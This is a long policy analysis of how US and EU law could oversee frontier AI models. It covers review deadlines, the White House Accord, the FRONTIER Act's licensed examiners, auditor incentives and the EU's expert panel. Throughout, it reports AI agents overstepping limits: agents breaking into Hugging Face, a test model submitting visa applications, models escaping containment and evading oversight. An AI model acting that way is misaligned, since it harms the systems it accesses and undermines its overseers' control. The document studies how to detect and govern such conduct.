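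American law lets companies proceed in some cases unless the regulator objects, and in others makes them wait for its decision. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger notify the competition authorities and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless the authorities ask for more information or sue. The authorities investigate only a few per cent of mergers in depth, which makes good use of a small staff. Until 2016, a manufacturer could similarly start producing a new industrial chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency if the agency did nothing. Congress then required the agency to reach a finding on each chemical before production begins. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2023 that the agency typically met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time.

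A staff shortage therefore harms different parties under the two rules. If the reviewer's silence counts as approval, the public bears the risk of an unexamined product, and the developer has little reason to want a better-funded reviewer. The developer may even gain by answering the testers' questions slowly, unless the clock stops while they wait. If silence counts as refusal, the delay hurts the developer, which then has a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers or easier reviews. An administration that dislikes the law could make it ineffective under the first rule by leaving posts vacant. Under the second, it could hold up a company it dislikes by doing nothing, without having to give a reason that a court could examine.

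How easily the government could undo a mistake also matters. A court can break up a merged company, though with difficulty, and a developer can still repair or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers after a late review. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, so the government's silence is a poor basis for releasing downloadable models with dangerous abilities.

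A law could also mix the two rules. If the reviewer missed its deadline, the developer could offer the model to a limited group of customers, such as the order's trusted partners, but would have to wait for an answer before the full release. A law that keeps approval by silence could at least require the NSA to announce which reviews it didn't finish, so that customers don't assume those models passed.

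### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has so far relied on promises from the companies. On 29 September Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI. According to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, and to try to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second promise closely describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

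The accord, which Trump calls "morally binding", has no legal force, so a company can't be fined under it for ignoring it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to enforce it indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. Those could include a signatory that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. But the FTC would be punishing a false statement to customers, and a company could avoid that risk by promising less.

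Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is a lawyer who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

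The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. It is also looking at how companies report hacks and other incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), so the report should appear by about 12 February 2027.

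At that meeting the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject goes beyond Executive Order 14409, whose test measures only cyber skills. The Force discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). In the same week the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was a test model of Anthropic's that had submitted visa applications. They did not say what would happen to companies that reported late. The Force cannot impose fines by itself, although Ferguson's commission has powers of its own.

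The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November and made it the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a commentary on the founding memorandum by the law firm Bracewell, the prosecutors will focus on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. They will also write guidance on judging companies' compliance measures and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

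The most concrete result so far came on 3 December, when members of the Force met the six signatories and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. By the same deadline, it is to announce a process for checking, among other things, that its models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then.

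These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The contents are harder to assess because the standards are internal and may differ among the six firms, and each firm hires its own auditor. The accord gives auditors no power to stop a release, even if they find a serious danger.

### Models that stay inside the company

Reviews before release miss the period when a developer uses a new model only internally. A company might finish training a model in January, use it all spring and summer to write software and run experiments, and submit it for review 30 days before an autumn release. Officials would know nothing about it for most of the year. A developer would never have to submit a model it didn't plan to release, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

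The bills' wording reflects this focus on release. S. 5061 applies when a developer puts a model on the market. Representative Lori Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines "deploy" much as S. 2938 does, as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. The bill also has tools that could apply before release, including emergency orders and evaluators embedded in companies, and its definitions mention loss of control and models that deceive their developer.

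A duty to report incidents can close part of the gap, because the deadline starts with an event rather than a model's release. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, companies would notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight. For the most serious threats, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress, as PYMNTS reports, citing Reuters. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 July, a week after the company recognised its models' role and two weeks after the attack ended. If the law had also counted the message-board use that one of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May as an incident, the company would have had to notify the government by early June, about a month before the attack. A legislature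 that wants warnings this early has to accept many reports of odd behaviour that turns out to be harmless.

An internal model can also matter without misbehaving if it speeds up the development of its successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that governments are badly informed about this. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper cites Anthropic's own figures, according to which the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

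Their concern is that recursive self-improvement could become a feedback loop. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that more efficient software means a proportionally larger workforce. One doubling of total effort then multiplies the workforce by 2^*r*. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes 2/2^*r* = 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 1.2, each takes about 87% as long as the one before, and if *r* is 1.9, about 54%. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the acceleration dies out.

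Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A developer would then make as much progress during a 30-day review as it would in about 300 days at today's pace. By the time officials finished reviewing a model, the developer could have far more capable successors in-house.

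Those are large assumptions, and the estimates rest on limited data. The paper acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments, or a few tasks that AI can't do, might slow or prevent the loop. It also concludes that productivity gains are not yet large enough to start it. Its case for monitoring depends less on the forecast being right than on the fact that most of the relevant data exist only inside the companies. Current reporting laws either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify what to measure.

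Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports, which would also go to outside auditors. To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, officials would need to know how companies divide their research spending among human staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers, and where shortages hold back progress. To notice one starting, they would track AI's share of research contributions and how fast algorithms become more efficient. A third group of reports, on control, would cover how a company decides to give an AI system a wider role in its research, which important decisions the system influences, how people oversee it, and what has gone wrong.

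Some of these are much easier to report than others. A company already knows what it spends on computing. Counting "research contributions" takes judgement, because an AI system may write thousands of lines of routine code while a human supplies the one idea that makes an experiment work. Unless a regulator fixed the method, two companies with the same practices could report very different shares, and either could choose the method that made it look less automated. Competitors would also pay well for these data, so the agency collecting them would have to keep them secret. The paper suggests that governments also consider independent evaluation, which would let an outsider check how a company arrived at its figures.

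Even accurate figures would not slow AI development. If a company reported that AI did 80% of its research, no federal law would require it to change course, and at the speeds the paper considers, Congress could not pass one in time. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare responses in advance and activate them as the evidence comes in. Legislators would have to decide beforehand which figure should trigger closer inspection and which a halt.

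## Can private examiners licensed by the state do the checking?

Compulsory review by the NSA or the Energy Department would need many officials who can examine a frontier model. Some legislators would rather leave that work to private organisations licensed by the state. Under such a law, a developer must hire a licensed examiner and open its work to inspection, but it needs no permission to release a model. The main federal proposal of this kind, the FRONTIER Act, calls the examiners independent verification organisations (IVOs).

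### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes this approach. They doubt that governments can write detailed rules for AI fast enough, and they don't want companies to regulate themselves. Under their scheme, legislators set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators compete to achieve it. Each private regulator gets a licence, develops its own rules and monitoring tools, and sells its services to AI companies. The companies must buy from a licensed regulator but may choose which. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients do too much harm.

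Competition is supposed to reward a private regulator that finds a cheaper or less intrusive way to reach the required outcome. It could just as easily reward one that ignores problems, and Hadfield and Clark rely on the state to notice when this happens. The state can do so for cars, because a large fleet has enough accidents each year to show which regulator's clients are worse. AI catastrophes should be so rare that a careless regulator's clients could go a decade without one. The state would then have to judge regulators by their methods, and for that it would need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

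### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had published in June.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets developers' duties by size. Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. A company that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months must also publish a safety framework, meaning its written procedures for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows them. Only companies with revenue above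 $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, probably a handful, must also retain a licensed IVO.

The annual auditor checks whether the company keeps its own promises, which are easy to keep if they are vague. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), a commentary on the June draft, gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a minimal framework written in general terms. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework, and everything else the company does about catastrophic risk, is good enough. Its assessment also covers models the company uses only internally.

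The bill lets officials raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training made it possible to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

### When do a model's benefits outweigh its risks?

A "catastrophic risk" under the bill is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices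 does not count as property damage. Ten thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would not qualify either, because no single incident reaches the threshold.

The IVO must then decide whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which they are if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An economist would read this as comparing expected values. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. At about $13 million per life, roughly the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × $13 million = $130 million a year, far less than the benefits, so the model passes.

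Now suppose the danger is that a superintelligent system kills everyone. Eight billion lives, valued at $13 million each, are worth about $10^17. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing them gives an expected loss of $104 billion a year, and the model fails. At one in ten million, the expected loss is about $10 billion a year, and the model passes. No test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the verdict would depend on the examiner's prior opinion about superintelligence.

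The test also counts all benefits together, including the company's profits, even though the people at risk may get none of them. And it doesn't require the company to reduce a risk further once the benefits outweigh it. A company with a very useful model could leave out a cheap safeguard that would halve the danger and still have "acceptable" mitigation. Congress could avoid this by also requiring any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

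### How an examiner gets and loses its licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan that describes its tests, how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them, how it will keep its methods up to date, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate before granting a licence.

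The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves most of the meaning of "independence" to regulations, due within 180 days of enactment, which must cover conflicts of interest, disclosure of an IVO's funding sources, and regular checks on its staff and leaders. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this rule-making authority as "narrow", but the rules will strongly affect who can get a licence. A lax rule would let in examiners with close ties to the AI companies, while a strict one might disqualify METR and almost everyone else who knows how to test a frontier model, since many of them have worked for those companies, used their free computing, or may want a job there.

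Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. Each panel would cover one or more specific catastrophic risks. For example, a panel of virologists might judge whether an applicant's biology tests are any good. The panels would have no say over individual models, and the Under Secretary could ignore their advice.

An IVO would lose its licence if its plan proved misleading, if it departed seriously from the plan, if its methods became obsolete or if it was no longer independent. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO therefore has a good reason to report weaknesses in writing. But someone must first discover that the model falls short, and unless an accident reveals this,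 that requires a second examination by people at least as skilled as the first examiners.

Loss of the licence is the main penalty for careless work, because the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few qualified groups would apply, because a small non-profit could not buy insurance against a disaster that costs billions.

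The title of one commentary, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, describes another problem. The bill gives the Under Secretary no money for licensing, and the fees it lets the office collect cover only a register of developers. The June draft would have given the job to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year, according to Bullock. A weak office could stop the whole scheme, because developers need not retain an IVO until a year after the office first licenses one with capacity for a client, and if it never did so, the duty would never begin. Even if the office worked promptly, it would need six months to write the rules and some months more to process applications, so the first compulsory assessments would probably come about two years after enactment.

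### What follows a bad report

An IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate a softer version first. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it is doing about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has a week to send a supplementary report.

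A developer that refuses access or misses these deadlines could pay up to $1 million a day, but refusing to carry out a recommendation is not a listed offence. The Under Secretary's rules must say when corrective action is mandatory, and a court might have to decide whether those rules can be enforced without a matching penalty. As it stands, a company could write on day 14 that it disagrees with its examiner, publish the report and continue. Bullock found the same gap in the June draft.

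The July bill does give the government a much stronger power for the worst cases. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, at which the government must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

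The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order states otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from formally complying while passing the dangerous abilities to a successor. Courts could review a provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose the use of its main product for weeks by the Secretary's decision alone.

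Some people in the industry might accept this because of what happened to Anthropic in June. On 12 June, according to Bullock, the government used its export control powers to forbid the company from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, improvised under powers not designed for AI and without due process for the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order, which would at least require written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date.

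However, the Secretary does not have to act on a referral. Bullock noted in July that the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. The developer can also decline a recommendation, and an order requires an imminent catastrophe, so neither can compel the developer to act when a model's safeguards are plainly inadequate but it will probably not hurt anyone soon.

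### The state versions

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. In its early form, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to seek certification, and those that obtained it would have had a legal defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The FRONTIER Act instead protects the examiner and compels developers to take part. Because developers in a voluntary scheme like SB 813's are buying protection from lawsuits, the certifier with the easiest terms attracts the most customers, and accident victims bear the losses when a model is wrongly certified.

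AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require less. AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints about misconduct. A public register would let a customer or journalist find out who is doing the audits and whether others have complained, but enrolment wouldn't test whether an auditor is any good. Neither bill was among the state frontier safety laws that Bullock counted in July 2026.

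Illinois went further and made audits compulsory. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" by auditors with "demonstrated competence". These phrases work in accounting because accountants have spent a century agreeing on what they mean, but frontier AI has few generally accepted standards yet. The Act does not license auditors or give any agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Bullock thinks the provision is well drafted and attributes these omissions to a state government's limited capacity to run a complex programme for companies based elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit, which applies to more companies than the IVO requirement does, is described in nearly the same words as the Illinois audit. But the FRONTIER Act does bar the developer and the auditor from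 having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits payment that depends on the result.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on audits of AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States are still drafting their own laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering compulsory audits and looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

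### When the examined company pays

In Illinois, and under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the AI company hires its own examiner. Bullock expects this to cause a race to the bottom in Illinois, because auditors will compete to give their customers the least trouble. Only a possible lawsuit after something goes wrong would discourage a company there from choosing a lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act adds the threat that the examiner will lose its licence.

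How much that threat helps depends on how many clients an examiner has. Suppose an IVO has *n* clients who pay equal fees. If it writes a harsh report, the client leaves with probability *q*, and the IVO loses one fee. If it writes a lenient report, the client stays, but the government finds out with probability *p* and revokes the licence, so the IVO loses all *n* fees. Honesty is the better business decision when *q* is less than *p* × *n*, or

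p > q / n.

Suppose half of all clients would leave after a harsh report. An IVO with ten clients has reason to be honest if the government detects leniency more than 5% of the time. With two clients, the government must detect it more than 25% of the time, and with one client, more than 50%. If five very large developers shared three IVOs, the average would be under two clients each. The calculation leaves out professional pride and reputation, which matter, but it also assumes that the government would revoke the licence. With so few IVOs, it might hesitate, because revoking it would leave a developer without an examiner. American prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005, when the accounting firm KPMG admitted helping clients evade taxes. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had collapsed after a conviction three years earlier, and prosecutors settled with KPMG instead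 of putting it on trial.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying examiners differently comes from audits of factory pollution in India, reported by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits several times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

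With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put them under new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

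Under the old rules the audits were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors had invented a number that would pass. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful when the plant wasn't their customer, so bad equipment or a lack of skill can't explain the old system's failure.

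The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured, compared with the other group, which is a moderate effect. The largest reductions came from the plants that had polluted most. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator could shut down serious offenders.

### Could the government assign examiners to AI companies?

Trahan's November outline moves in the same direction. The government would assign evaluators to developers and guarantee them access, and officials could order a developer to correct problems the evaluators find. Corrective orders would give officials an option between making recommendations and using emergency powers. The July text already includes a duty to provide access but lets developers impose "reasonable" security restrictions, so guaranteed access would strengthen that duty. Much will depend on the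 wording, and Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

If examiners are assigned and clients can't leave them, *q* in the formula is zero, and even a small chance of detection makes honesty the better choice. That part of the Gujarat result should carry over to AI, because it depends on who controls the examiner's income, which matters to an AI tester as much as to a pollution auditor.

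Random assignment would help less, because there would be so few examiners. If there were three IVOs and the government drew lots every year, each developer would have a one-in-three chance of keeping the same IVO. The examiners would know they were likely to meet every developer again soon, and staff might still hope for a job at one of them. After each rotation, a new team might also need months to understand how a company trains and monitors its models, and the old team would take knowledge of the company's secrets with it when it went to examine a rival. A fixed term of perhaps three or four years, which the developer can't shorten, might be a better compromise than an annual draw. If officials chose the examiners, an administration could send a lenient one to a company it liked.

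The Gujarat researchers could also check the auditors' work, because an engineer with the same instrument could take a second reading at the same chimney. AI examiners have no comparable measurement for the FRONTIER Act's test, which is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against which standards. That difficulty is real, though companies that would rather not face audits have an interest in raising it.

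Repeat checks would still be possible for part of the work. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. This would catch invented or careless results, but not an examiner that honestly ran the wrong tests, and two teams using the same methods could miss the same danger. Staffing the second team would also take experts away from running new tests.

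The Gujarat experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking of examiners together. A law that copied only the assignment might have a much smaller effect. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator with the power to punish. Honest reports about AI models would not make anyone safer if developers could ignore them, so the corrective orders in Trahan's outline matter at least as much as the change in who picks the examiner.

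Central payment and repeat checks look more useful than a lottery if Congress has to choose. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and the Under Secretary could pay the IVOs from it. Central payment would work as well with a few examiners as with many. But the government would then control the examiners' income, and they might hesitate to criticise a model that the administration wanted released.

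### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have also promised to admit third-party evaluators without waiting for Congress. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies do this, and he committed Anthropic to it whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator would work inside the company for months instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. By attending ordinary meetings and reading internal logs, the evaluator might notice that a research model has started to probe forbidden systems, or that managers have overruled a safety team, long before either appears in a report. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in is the sort of system that only an insider would have seen in time.

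Because both commitments are voluntary, each company decides what its evaluators may see and can change its mind. OpenAI also set the limits of METR's July investigation. The White House Accord does little to change this, because each company picks its own auditor.

No US statute gives an embedded evaluator a fixed term. Unless a contract provides otherwise, the company that invited the evaluator can end the arrangement, possibly without giving a reason. Dismissing an evaluator publicly would be embarrassing, particularly if the chief executive had promised not to. Declining to renew a contract, or moving the evaluator to a less sensitive project, would attract much less attention. In banking, where the idea is older, American regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks. A bank can complain about these examiners but can't dismiss them, because they work for the government.

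The FRONTIER Act could give AI evaluators some of that protection. It requires "ongoing assessment" and access to staff and systems, so an IVO could station people at a developer, and the government could fine the developer for shutting them out. But the July text puts no limit on changing examiners, so the developer could still replace the whole IVO. Having the government assign the IVO would prevent this, as long as the final text also stops the developer from ending the assignment.

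## What can panels of independent scientists do?

An evaluator inside an AI company depends on the company or the government for access and income. Scientists who keep their university posts have less to lose by reporting bad news, and governments have set up several panels of them to advise on AI. No existing panel can stop a model's release. The European Union's panel comes closest, because its members can formally warn a regulator that can fine companies and take models off the market.

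### The EU's panel of sixty

The AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to appoint a panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission named the first 60 on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

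At least four-fifths of the members must come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. That leaves at most 12 places for people from elsewhere, a tight limit since so much of the experience of testing frontier models is in Britain and the United States. The European Commission's published list includes 11 members from outside these countries, among them Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper on licensing, is one of the Swedish members. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as its chair.

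During their term, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They may have worked for a developer in the past. They must publish a declaration of their interests and those of close relatives. The ban on contracts applies to the expert personally, so it is less clear how it affects a scientist whose organisation tests a developer's models for a fee.

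The Act also requires that members neither "seek nor take instructions from anyone", according to the copy of *Article 68* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This includes the Commission, even though it chooses the members, appoints the chair and decides whose term to renew.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground could cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because the Commission can designate such a model as systemic based on its abilities or reach.

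Members can start preparing an alert without waiting for a request, but they would do this work unpaid, because the regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested. If three members want a hearing with outside witnesses, the chair can ask the panel's secretariat to organise one.

The panel needs the Commission's help to see a developer's internal documents. At least a third of the members, 20 of the 60, must authorise a rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) to ask the Commission's AI Office to demand the documents. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without them and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, and must give reasons if it refuses.

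Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read what the company sends. But an alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, so at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would have to trust their colleagues' account of documents they can't read. The majority also appears to be of all 60 members, not just those who vote, so if 20 were too busy to take part, 31 of the remaining 40 would have to agree. The panel's rules of procedure could make this easier by counting anyone who doesn't object by a deadline as agreeing.

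The alert must give a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel and can later use that channel to correct or withdraw it. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can first ask for more information, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closes an alert. If the Office decides to use its powers, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on its measures.

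If an alert relied on company documents, nine weeks could easily pass before the Commission opened a case: two for the AI Office to consider the request, four for the company to reply, one for the vote and two for the AI Office's decision. The attack on Hugging Face was over in less than a week. Alerts are better suited to lasting dangers, such as a model on sale with weak safeguards against biological misuse.

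### What the Commission can do next

The Commission can begin by requiring the developer to supply documents and information. In its request, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert, it can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or other technical means. It may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation. Under the rules, panel members can test a developer's model directly only if the Commission appoints them in this way.

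The Commission can then require the developer to correct a breach of the Act. It can require safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The developer may instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

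A developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores an order risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and for one with €50 billion the maximum is €1.5 billion. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

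### The first months of enforcement

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and in late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies, including several Chinese ones, received them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said around ten companies, all with highly advanced models, were asked about security. The others were asked about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reports her saying that the Commission had also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test the models.

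The panel became involved at a special meeting on 9 October, where it discussed losses of control, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor the models. It then contributed questions to a second set of requests that the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

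Helping to write questions is a modest but useful role. A company can answer a general question about its security by describing its policy in general terms. It has less room to be vague when asked to list every escape, and a false answer can lead to a fine. Specialists are also more likely to know which details a developer might leave out.

A panel can't learn about an incident from a company that has not noticed it. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

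The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert by early December. The Commission's account of the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, mentions none and says members were still defining their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. The regulation does not expressly require alerts to be published, so the panel may have issued one confidentially. There was also no sign that the Commission had gone beyond requests for information. In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty, and in November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step.

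### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

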